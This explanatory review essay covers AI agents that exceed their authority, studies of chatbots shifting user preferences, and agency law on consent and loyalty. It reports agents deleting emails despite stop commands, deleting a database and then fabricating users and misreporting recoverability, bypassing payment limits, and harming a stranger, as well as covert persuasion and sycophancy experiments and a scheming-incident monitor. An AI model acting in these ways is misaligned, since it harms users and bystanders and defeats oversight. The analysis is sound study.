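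Huang adds that a few weeks earlier, Amazon had set a target for engineers to use its AI coding tools for at least 80 percent of their weekly work. The target may help explain why an agent was doing this job with so much access, though it doesn't explain the agent's decision.

### An instruction that dropped out of memory

A director of alignment at Meta gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email. Huang reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't take action until I tell you to." By her own account, the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several commands from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to get to her computer to end the process. By then, according to Wang and colleagues, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

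The agent had behaved well for weeks, but this was a single overreach rather than gradual drift. It followed the instruction until its memory system dropped it, and then broke it completely. Chen found the same failure in experiments where a summary left out the user's limits. The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting but not why it continued, because her commands to stop came after the loss.

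The test inbox was reasonable preparation and would probably have revealed an agent that misunderstood the request, but not a failure that depended on conditions found only in the real inbox. AuthorizationBench also found that an agent's good record on one kind of task was weak evidence about how it would behave on another.

An entrepreneur who used Replit's coding agent had a similar experience. He put his main limits in capital letters, and for eight days the agent performed well enough, though he was beginning to lose trust in it. On the ninth day it deleted 1,206 records of company executives, made up 4,000 users to cover the damage, and wrongly told him he could not get the data back. Huang presents this as a series of individually plausible operations that nobody challenged. But the agent was under an explicit order to change nothing. The operations were plausible only if one ignored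 that order, and deleting the database was a breach on its own.

### Complaints on Reddit

News reports tend to leave out smaller failures, which people are more likely to complain about online. *Babysitting AI Agents* draws on 163,487 posts by about 83,000 people in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. Several of the largest communities are about coding tools. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, looked for passages in which an agent did a task in a way the user had not expected. They left out general complaints and cases where the agent simply wasn't capable enough.

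The researchers developed a list of 23 types of failure and had a language model apply it to all the posts. The model found 6,623 passages describing such failures in 4,367 posts. Of these, 7.5 percent described "unsanctioned scope expansion", meaning that the agent did things outside the task. Another 4.2 percent described an agent that took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. People more often complained that an agent had ignored an explicit instruction (13.0 percent) or departed from the expected course of the work, such as an agreed plan (11.5 percent). In a check against human readers, the model was nearly always right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

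These percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks. If an agent's only fault was to exceed its scope once in a million tasks, that fault would account for 100 percent of complaints. A failure's share can also change when its frequency does not. Over the 18 months, complaints about agents departing from instructions and plans fell from 31 to 21 percent of the total, while complaints about wasted time and money rose. Agents may have become better at following instructions, as the researchers suggest, or people may have found more to complain about in other areas.

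People complained more than three times as often about agents that acted without asking as about agents that asked too much. This seems to be only weak evidence against the worry that users will find questions annoying, because a needless question takes a few seconds and few people would write a post about it.

The researchers then asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, giving each person scenarios for five of the 23 types. How often a type appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many people had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). For example, 13 of 16 people had encountered excessive flattery or apology from an agent, but this type made up only 1.3 percent of the Reddit passages. The comparison is rough because only 14 to 17 people judged each type, but it gives no support for using Reddit to rank failures by frequency.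 The researchers used the posts only to identify types of failure.

None of the 23 types is a change that builds up over many tasks. The closest is departure from a plan, which happens within one task. The researchers kept searching until they found no new types, so either slow change is rare in these communities or people there don't notice or describe it.

### Counting incidents on X

The Loss of Control Observatory continuously looks for such reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the Observatory's method and first results.

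Between October 2025 and March 2026, their software collected 3.39 million posts on X that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, read those along with their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, which the researchers define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. They kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

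Most of these incidents are less sinister than the name suggests. An incident can qualify even if the agent hid nothing and only acted against its user's wishes. In one clear case of overreach, a user asked a coding agent to set up a demonstration account for an app, and the agent got around the limits of the free version by writing a paid subscription directly into the company's live database. The set also includes the inbox case.

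The total depends heavily on the researchers' cutoff score of 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, meaning that scheming or something related to it was the likelier explanation but the evidence was partial, the behavior minor or the source open to doubt. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and Claude agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other. But both the experts and Claude saw only the posts. Screenshots are easier to fake than chat links, and they can leave out what the user did to provoke the agent. The researchers told the model to mark down doubtful posts, and they accept that some false reports may remain.

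Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion of the subject doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say agents may be misbehaving more, people may be using them more, or users may be posting better evidence.

The rise in incidents in July 2026 was less dramatic than headlines suggested, and was mostly a return to the spring level after a quieter June. The Observatory logged more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, but it had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March. The centre's own daily figures, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, show a record 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8 percent above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

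*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, is a much smaller and stricter collection. It contains 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, each scored for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and how much it concealed. Gradual drift is unlikely to qualify, because each step looks reasonable and the agent may never recognize that it has gone too far.

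### Why the counts give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tasks. None of these collections contains the number of tasks, and each contains only the failures that someone noticed and made public. Suppose people give agents $N$ tasks in a month, the agent oversteps in a share $p$ of them, the user notices a share $d$ of those failures, and a share $s$ of the noticed failures ends up in a post that the Observatory finds. The expected number of reports is

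$$R = N \times p \times d \times s$$

In a hypothetical example, agents perform 30 million tasks and fail in one of every 1,000. Users notice half of the failures and post reports of one in 50 of those, for a total of 300. If agents instead failed in one task out of 10 but users noticed only one failure in 200, there would still be 300 reports, although the failure rate would be a hundred times higher. A rise in reports could likewise come from a rise in the number of tasks, the failure rate, the share of failures noticed or the share of those posted. Benchmarks such as AuthorizationBench have a known number of tasks, but their designers chose those tasks to tempt the agent.

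The formula also shows why comparisons between types of failure are unreliable. Wang and colleagues found 261 boundary violations and 56 cases of drift. If boundary violations were ten times as likely as drift to reach a database, drift would be about twice as common. Nobody knows the true ratio, but there are good reasons to think boundary violations are more likely to reach one.

Most entries in the incident databases begin as news stories. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that news coverage favors what is novel, emotional or measurably harmful, and that technical failures with modest consequences rarely get covered. The four cases described in detail here all had something to attract attention. One happened at a newspaper, one affected a reviewer, one took down a cloud service, and one involved an expert on AI control who lost control of her own agent. An ordinary user whose agent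 accepted a low offer for a keyboard would probably just complain to a friend, and the incident would be unlikely to reach a database.

The Observatory relies less on journalists, but its data are biased toward software developers, who posted most of its 2026 cases according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Developers use agents heavily and can often inspect what an agent changed. People who use agents to shop or manage their calendars have less to inspect. The Observatory believes its figures are too low because a user has to notice an incident, see that it matters and post about it before anyone can count it.

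Agents sometimes harm people other than their users. Eastern Eye and Wang et al. both describe an OpenClaw agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class, which freed a place for its user. The agent could not restore the stranger's position afterward. The stranger had no dealings with the agent and would have had no reason to suspect that one was involved.

### Slow change leaves nothing to report

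In *Babysitting AI Agents*, users rated how serious each type of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally thought the most serious types, including acting without asking, were also the hardest to notice. These ratings were opinions about written scenarios and don't measure what people actually catch. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. But those who had missed a failure would have said they never experienced it, so the ratings from experience probably overstate how noticeable failures are.

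Gradual drift is especially hard to notice because nothing goes wrong at any particular moment. When an agent deletes a database, there is a date, a victim and often a screenshot. The Observatory's searches depend on words of alarm and an image, and a user has no reason to post either when a detergent order costs 90 cents more than the last one. In one incident in its set, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spent months repeatedly telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. This was steady deception rather than drift. The user could catch a false statement by checking it against the facts, whereas noticing drift requires comparing many actions with the original instruction.

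The databases lack the information needed for such a comparison. Wang and colleagues list several things that neither database records, including how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, and whether anyone could undo the result. Identifying drift would also require the user's original wording and a full history of the agent's actions. The companies that run agents may have both, but they have little reason to check them for drift when customers haven't complained.

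The shopper's case could have appeared in one of these collections. If she had opened her December statement and posted a screenshot of the missing loyalty points, a researcher might have found the post and correctly coded it as a single action outside her agent's authority. The screenshot would not have shown the detergent.

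## Experiments on whether people's preferences change

The shopper's order history can't show whether she came to want the $12.90 detergent or just stopped reading receipts. Experiments can better distinguish between the two, because researchers can ask people what they want, randomly assign them to different AI systems, and ask again later.

The experiments measure several things that "preference change" could mean. People may report a different attitude toward one issue, such as a tax. Their values, the broad priorities behind many decisions, may change. They may choose differently when money or effort is at stake. They may also rely on the AI more, which changes whom they ask rather than what they want. Any of these changes can last for minutes or months.

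### Two tests of hidden persuasion

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. The participants then discussed eight such scenarios with chatbots. In four of the discussions, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue for moving the participant's rating toward 5, the middle of the scale. In the other four, a second chatbot avoided moral questions, so each participant served as their own control.

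Forty-seven people came back two weeks later. Their ratings that were initially above 5 had fallen from 7.48 before the conversations to 6.98 right after them, and to 6.81 at the two-week follow-up. Twenty-six people had also initially rated some target scenarios below 5, and those ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Average ratings of the comparison scenarios barely changed. Participants' views on how severely to punish the offenders changed little and inconsistently.

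A far larger study found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

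### Why the two results differ

Teng and colleagues chose their sample size to detect large effects, and small studies like this tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Their two-week comparison of the two chatbots barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), after they removed two outliers. The political study had 60 times as many people. If its three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of two would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The true effect of the hidden arguments could therefore be zero, but is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

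The moral study also has a problem with its comparison scenarios. People's ratings vary from day to day, and unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones. Because the chatbot always argued toward the middle, this shift would look like persuasion. It wouldn't show up in the average for the comparison scenarios, where high ratings moving down and low ratings moving up offset each other. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Having the chatbot sometimes argue away from the middle would have tested it more directly.

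Some of the disagreement comes from the units. Teng and colleagues report effects of up to about two standard deviations, but they divide by the spread of ratings that they had already sorted into high and low. The half-point shift toward leniency looks large because that spread is narrow. Dividing the shift by the spread of the comparison scenarios (1.23 points) instead gives about 0.4 standard deviations, close to the 0.36 for one open conversation about politics. The two studies may therefore have found roughly similar effects from a focused conversation. The shift toward strictness is still much larger by this measure, but it comes from only 26 people.

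Hiding the purpose doesn't seem to explain why the political chatbot had so little effect, because the moral chatbot hid its purpose too. Users rated the moral chatbot as likable and as convincing as the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't notice it was trying to influence them. That inference goes slightly beyond the evidence, since people can like a chatbot and still notice such an attempt.

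A better explanation is how much of the argument people encountered. The participants in Hong Kong had to discuss every scenario, while the chatbot users in the political study might seldom have mentioned the policy. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In the simplest version,

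$$\text{average effect} = r \times a$$

where $r$ is the share of people who receive the argument and $a$ is its average effect on those who do. If the hidden arguments worked as well as the open conversation, so that $a = 0.36$, an average of 0.034 would mean that only about 9 percent of users received them. If everyone received them, they were about a tenth as effective. The averages are compatible with either.

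The topic may also have contributed. Most people have no settled opinion about an imaginary manager and lose nothing by changing their minds, whereas many have already heard the arguments about economic policy. Neither study varied the topic, so this is a guess.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for politics, but it may not apply to an agent that buys detergent every few weeks, which doesn't have to wait for its user to bring up the subject.

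### How long open persuasion lasts

The effects of open persuasion usually fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o, and between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month later. David Rand, a senior author of experiments on voters, said that about half the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). If the 21-point shift in the political study faded to 40 percent of its original size, about 8 points would remain after a month, far more than the hidden arguments achieved. Changes in moral judgments that don't fade at all over two weeks are unusual by comparison, which is another reason for a larger replication.

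A chatbot can also make people less sure of a view without changing it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told GPT-4 to strengthen or weaken the political views of 1,968 people, with non-political conversations as a control. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but never increased it. This result fits poorly with the simulation in which a flattering chatbot made users certain of a falsehood, though the simulated users started out undecided and talked for 100 rounds. Lower confidence could also affect delegation, because people who are less sure what they want have less reason to object to their agent's guess.

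These studies all measured what people said. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also measured donations of real money. Across 18,978 conversations, AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In the final study, the AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting donations for Save the Children. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

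A donation costs money, so it is stronger evidence of influence than a rating. But someone can give once because they heard a good case, and a month later care no more about children's charities than before.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that results like these have not carried over to the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use the same systems. The eight-week experiment supports this view. The lack of visible cases is weaker evidence, since a small shift of opinion across many people would be hard to see.

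### Ten minutes with an impartial assistant

Nobody told the shopper's agent to change her mind, so studies of AI that isn't meant to persuade are closer to her situation. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

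Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help participants think and never to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a values questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 6. For each person, the researchers subtracted the weight given to social values, such as caring for others and keeping to tradition, from the weight given to personal values, such as independence and achievement.

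The conversations moved this score toward personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than reading did, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The effect was similar for all three chatbots. The score moved mostly because people gave more weight to their own success, while their concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. People's ratings of a chatbot did not predict how far their scores moved, so asking users whether they trust their assistant probably wouldn't reveal whom it had influenced.

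After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between the groups was close to zero. The effect therefore disappeared within a typical session of 29 minutes. About a third of the gap closed because the comparison group had also moved toward personal values by then. Perhaps the conversations partly sped up a change that writing about such dilemmas would have caused anyway. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, so Rahman and colleagues can't separate the effect of talking from that of the extra time.

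A preference change that lasts only minutes can have long-term consequences if the person makes a lasting decision during that time. Suppose the shopper's agent discussed refills with her and then asked whether to update her standing instruction. She would answer while the conversation was still affecting her priorities, and the agent would follow her answer for months.

Changes in values can also last longer when someone deliberately tries to cause them. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments with small to medium effects, and a 30-minute exercise whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. These interventions targeted particular values directly, which an ordinary assistant has no reason to do.

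### A month of daily conversation

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose AI for discussing personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both.

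| Daily topic | Would choose AI, start | Would choose AI, end | Would choose a human, start | Would choose a human, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal, but their table suggests a broader effect. The free-choice group moved toward AI almost as much as the personal group, although only 9.6 percent of its conversations were for emotional support, compared with 43.1 percent in the personal group. Either a few personal conversations are enough to shift preferences, or some everyday conversations have a similar effect. The free-choice group's move away from humans was smaller and not clearly different from the non-personal group's.

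No group went without AI, but the non-personal group is a reasonable substitute because it was studied over the same month and barely changed. A bigger concern is that the researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analyzed only 981, mostly because the others skipped tasks or surveys. The groups' initial rates of choosing AI, 31.6 and 20.2 percent, were also further apart than random assignment would normally leave them. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have dropped out of the group that had to do so. The analysis adjusts for initial preferences, but those who stayed may also have been easier to win over.

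In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, then assigned each person a partner at random. After five minutes of conversation, 70.1 percent of those who had talked with an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked with a stranger. The effect held even among people who had not been given the kind of partner they asked for.

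An assigned experience therefore changed what people said they wanted, even though no one tried to persuade them. This is a mild but real version of the dinner example, in which a user came to value takeaway because the agent had ordered it. The researchers measured only stated choices and did not check whom people turned to afterward.

### Three weeks of flattery

A flattering chatbot is a middle case, because it is instructed to agree with people rather than steer them in a particular direction. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations each with a version of GPT-4o that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The topics were situations in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.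 A fourth group had no AI conversations.

People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the flattery group preferred this less strongly than the neutral group, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). People in the flattery group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Flattery did not significantly affect the study's other three main outcomes: how well people felt others understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how favorably they compared themselves with others.

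The gap in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a quick adjustment than a gradual drift. Only participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations. An agent with a year of memory might strengthen that feeling further, but the study didn't test one. The last survey came at the end of the three weeks, so the results don't show whether the effects outlasted the conversations.

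Ibrahim and colleagues also used an unusually neutral chatbot as the comparison. Because ordinary models tend to flatter, the researchers ran its replies through the model a second time to remove any supportive language. The results therefore measure the effect of adding flattery, not the effect of a typical product.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A user's decision to keep an agent is therefore weak evidence that it serves her well.

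### Users who hand over the judgment

In these experiments, people talked because researchers had asked them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A user's value judgments were at risk if, for example, they asked Claude who was right in a quarrel with their partner and simply accepted its answer. Their actions were at risk if they let Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

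Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, estimates that they occurred in about one in 2,100 conversations for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, someone who had five a day would have a 58 percent chance of at least one severe case involving value judgments over a year. But the cases mostly involve people who repeatedly ask for guidance on emotional decisions, so a few users probably have many and most have none.

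In most of these conversations, people asked Claude "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer without being pushed. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. It becomes harmful when the result conflicts with what the person values.

They found no case in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably been distorted. But their method relied on signs such as regret within the same conversation, so it could miss people whose values had really changed, since they would have nothing to regret.

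They did find such evidence for actions, in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about one in 5,600. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to return and say so.

Users' ratings gave little warning of distortion. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with the potential to distort judgments or actions received more approval than average. Approval fell below average only when there were signs that the distortion had happened. An agent that learned from its user's immediate approval might therefore miss a later drop in approval. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic can't tell whether this reflects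 changes in the models, in how people use them or in who leaves ratings.

### Attitudes, values, choices and reliance

The experiments look less contradictory when sorted by what they measured and when.

| Experiment | People | Kind of change measured | Result | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion on moral scenarios | 53 | Attitude | Shifted | Two weeks after the conversations |
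| Hidden persuasion on an economic policy | 3,160 | Attitude | Almost no shift | Eight weeks |
| Impartial help with dilemmas | 200 | Priority among values | Shifted, then faded | The next task |
| Daily conversations | 981 | Reliance (stated choice of confidant) | Shifted if topics were personal or free | 28 days |
| Flattering advice | 1,364 | Reliance (stated source of advice) | Shifted slightly | Three weeks |

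None of these experiments shows a lasting change in values. Teng and colleagues describe their result that way, but they asked people about the same few scenarios the chatbot had discussed with them. Someone who becomes more lenient about one manager's nepotism doesn't necessarily care less about fairness. Some participants also became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, which is hard to explain as a change in an underlying value. The value priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured are closer to what people usually mean by "values", but those moved back within minutes.

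There is less evidence about choices than about attitudes. Of the results here, only the donations to Save the Children involved a choice that cost people money. In the flattery study, people's stated interest in advice from AI rose, but the time they spent with others did not change. A stated preference can therefore shift without much change in the person's life, at least over three weeks.

Participants' reliance on AI changed slightly in both of the longer studies that did not try to persuade them of a particular view. This matters even if a user's other preferences stay the same, because people who rely on an agent more may check it less. Neither study measured checking. Both covered confiding and advice, and people who are willing to tell a chatbot about a quarrel may not trust it with their bank card.

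### From talking to acting

None of these studies used an agent that acts for a person. The closest case is that of the Claude users who sent messages as drafted, but they could read the text and decide whether to send it. The shopper's agent, by contrast, completes a purchase before she sees anything.

Some findings should carry over to shopping agents, because an agent that explains its purchases is making an argument, even without a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 200-word written message had about 70 percent of the effect of a conversation with the same model. A paragraph about packaging waste under each order confirmation could therefore have some influence on a shopper who reads it.

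If the user doesn't read what the agent writes, it can influence her only through what it does. It stocks her cupboard with a certain detergent, makes $12.90 the usual price and stops buying her old coffee brand. Conversation studies don't measure whether people come to like what someone else keeps choosing for them, or stop noticing the price. The experiments with assigned partners come closest, because a single experience changed what people said they would choose next. But that experience was talking about their feelings for five minutes, which is much more vivid than using a slightly different detergent.

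The small effect in the eight-week study is therefore only partly reassuring about agents. The hidden arguments may have failed because the topic seldom came up, whereas a shopping agent deals with its topic on every order. They may also have failed because people resist arguments against what they already believe. A user with firm views about her shopping might then be just as hard to sway, but people probably hold weaker opinions about detergent than about economic policy.

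There is also little evidence so far that influence accumulates. Eight weeks of hidden arguments had almost no total effect, and the effect of flattery on advice-seeking appeared early and did not grow. The 28-day trial compared only the start and the end, so it can't show what happened in between. If preferences for household products behave similarly, the shopper probably wants much the same things in December as she did in January, and she has more likely said nothing about the $12.90 detergent because she hasn't looked at the price than because she has come to accept it.

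## Rules on consent, disclosure and loyalty

Courts have long had rules for when silence, like the shopper's about the $12.90 detergent, counts as permission for a human agent such as a broker, lawyer or relative to act. These rules don't apply directly to software, but most legal proposals for AI agents borrow from them.

### What a human agent may do

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules of American agency law. A Restatement summarizes judge-made law and isn't binding until a court adopts it, though courts often do. Under the Restatement's definition, a human agent has actual authority to take an action if, when taking it, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it. That belief must be based on something the principal said or did.

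Authority also extends to steps "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, such as buying gasoline when the job is to drive a package across the country. Open Casebook's teaching materials *Agency Law* (2025) illustrate the limits with two examples of a bike shop assistant. In one, the owner hands over $5 for a cup of coffee and the assistant orders a $12,000 espresso machine on the owner's account. In the other, the assistant reads in a magazine that shop owners like their assistants to fetch coffee, and buys a $5 cup at the owner's expense. Probably neither assistant had actual authority. The second purchase was modest and well meant, but the assistant got the idea from the magazine, not from the owner. An AI agent makes the same mistake if it donates a user's loyalty points to reforestation because people who care about sustainability tend to like it.

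Instructions to human agents are incomplete too. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with the problem of aligning an AI system that has an incomplete objective. In their example, a principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. The human agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the mail has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

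Under these rules, the January detergent was plainly within the shopper's instruction. A reasonable person might also call April's 12 percent premium small, but would hardly call October's 29 percent small. A human agent's authority would probably have ended somewhere between the two, though the rule doesn't set an exact limit.

The law is clearer about the reference point, which is what the agent believed when placing each order, so the context can change during the year. But that belief must be based on something the principal said or did, and the agent's own April order is neither. A human agent who cited the $12.00 refill to justify the $12.90 one would need to show that the principal had accepted the $12.00 one.

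Even if no one revokes it, authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the shopper lost her job in August, a human agent who knew about it should have stopped paying extra for refills, or at least asked. An AI agent that also read her email might have had the same reason to stop.

### When silence gives permission

According to a Restatement comment quoted in DeMott's *Ratification*, courts deciding whether an agent reasonably interpreted the principal's wishes consider whether the principal knew of similar earlier actions and went along with them. A principal's silence can therefore widen a human agent's authority, but only for actions similar to those the principal knew about.

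The shopper checked her first few orders, which cost about 5 percent more than her usual detergent, and didn't object. Her silence suggests that she accepts further orders at about that price, but it is no evidence that she accepts the $12.90 refill, because she never saw that order.

A store could reply that she had the order confirmations in her inbox. A related case gives that reply some weight. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports a federal appeals court's ruling that a company had not approved its agent's unlawful acts, because it didn't know about them and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. An unread confirmation might count as such information, depending on what it showed. She would have good reason to investigate if it said "$2.90 more than your usual detergent", but little if it said only "Detergent,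 $12.90".

*Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, a 2009 Nebraska case in the Open Casebook materials, addressed how similar the new action must be to earlier ones. Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years, and she never objected. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers while she waited in her room, including an optional agreement to settle any dispute by private arbitration. After her death he sued the home for negligence, and the home tried to enforce the agreement. The state's supreme court held that he had authority to sign the required papers but not the optional one, which gave up her right to a jury trial.

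A Pennsylvania federal court reached the opposite result in 2014 on different facts. John Batz, who was blind, told a nurse that his wife should sign for him and stayed in the room while she read and signed everything, including an arbitration agreement. The court held the agreement valid because he had asked her to sign those documents.

The choice about the shopper's loyalty points resembles the Nebraska arbitration agreement. It came up during work she had approved, it was optional, and it gave away something of hers. A year of detergent orders, even ones she had read, wouldn't authorize a human agent to make that choice. The coffee is harder to judge because it was an ordinary purchase at the same price.

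The points' expiry date also does little to justify acting without the user's consent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the law recognizes agency of necessity, which doesn't depend on the principal's consent, only in narrow circumstances. Points that expire at the end of the month are hardly an emergency when the agent can reach their owner by phone.

### Approval after the fact

A principal can also approve an unauthorized action later, which lawyers call ratification. The action then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start. DeMott explains that the principal must know all the material facts and that the approval must identify what it covers. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Ratification* requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge.

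DeMott's main example shows how specific approval has to be. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other side's insurer argued that the client had approved the settlement by taking this money. A Colorado court refused to draw that conclusion without further investigation, because nothing the client signed for the fund indicated that he approved the settlement.

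Keeping the benefit of an action can count as approval, and the shopper did use the detergent. But she could argue that she didn't know the price. Saying in a December survey that she is happy with her detergent wouldn't count as approving the premium either, since the survey contained no information about it.

Suppose she now sees the full list and says that 29 percent is fine. That settles the past orders, but because she now knows about them, leaving the instruction unchanged starts to count toward permission for similar orders in future. Someone may accept last year's spending without wanting it to continue, so an agent should ask separately whether she accepts what it bought and whether it should keep buying it.

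### Informing the principal and being loyal

Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that a human agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's work, even if the principal doesn't ask. A human buyer who had raised the premium from 5 to 29 percent should probably have told the principal. An agent must sometimes also ask what an instruction means, although Kolt notes that asking takes the principal's time and can undermine the point of delegating.

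The duty is harder to apply to software because it covers what the agent knows or should know, and Kolt points out that researchers still can't reliably establish what an AI system "knows". Prices are an easier case because a shopping agent has both numbers in its records.

Human agents also owe their principals loyalty. They may not take a benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else. The principal can waive these protections only after the agent has disclosed the material facts, and only for a particular transaction or a specified type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course of the work. A general instruction to "do whatever you think best" would not let a purchasing agent collect secret commissions.

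Riedl and Desai show how an AI agent could fall short of this standard. A user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for and will probably never learn about the cheaper offer.

A loyalty rule wouldn't prevent drift by itself, since the shopper's agent could have reached $12.90 without a conflict of interest. It would remove one possible cause, a commission on expensive refills, which could easily bias the agent toward them.

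### Why the software can't be the legal agent

None of these duties binds the AI system itself. Kolt quotes a comment in the Restatement that a computer program can't be an agent under common law, because programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kleinberger (2011) takes the same position in a textbook. An agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model has no legal personality and can't consent.

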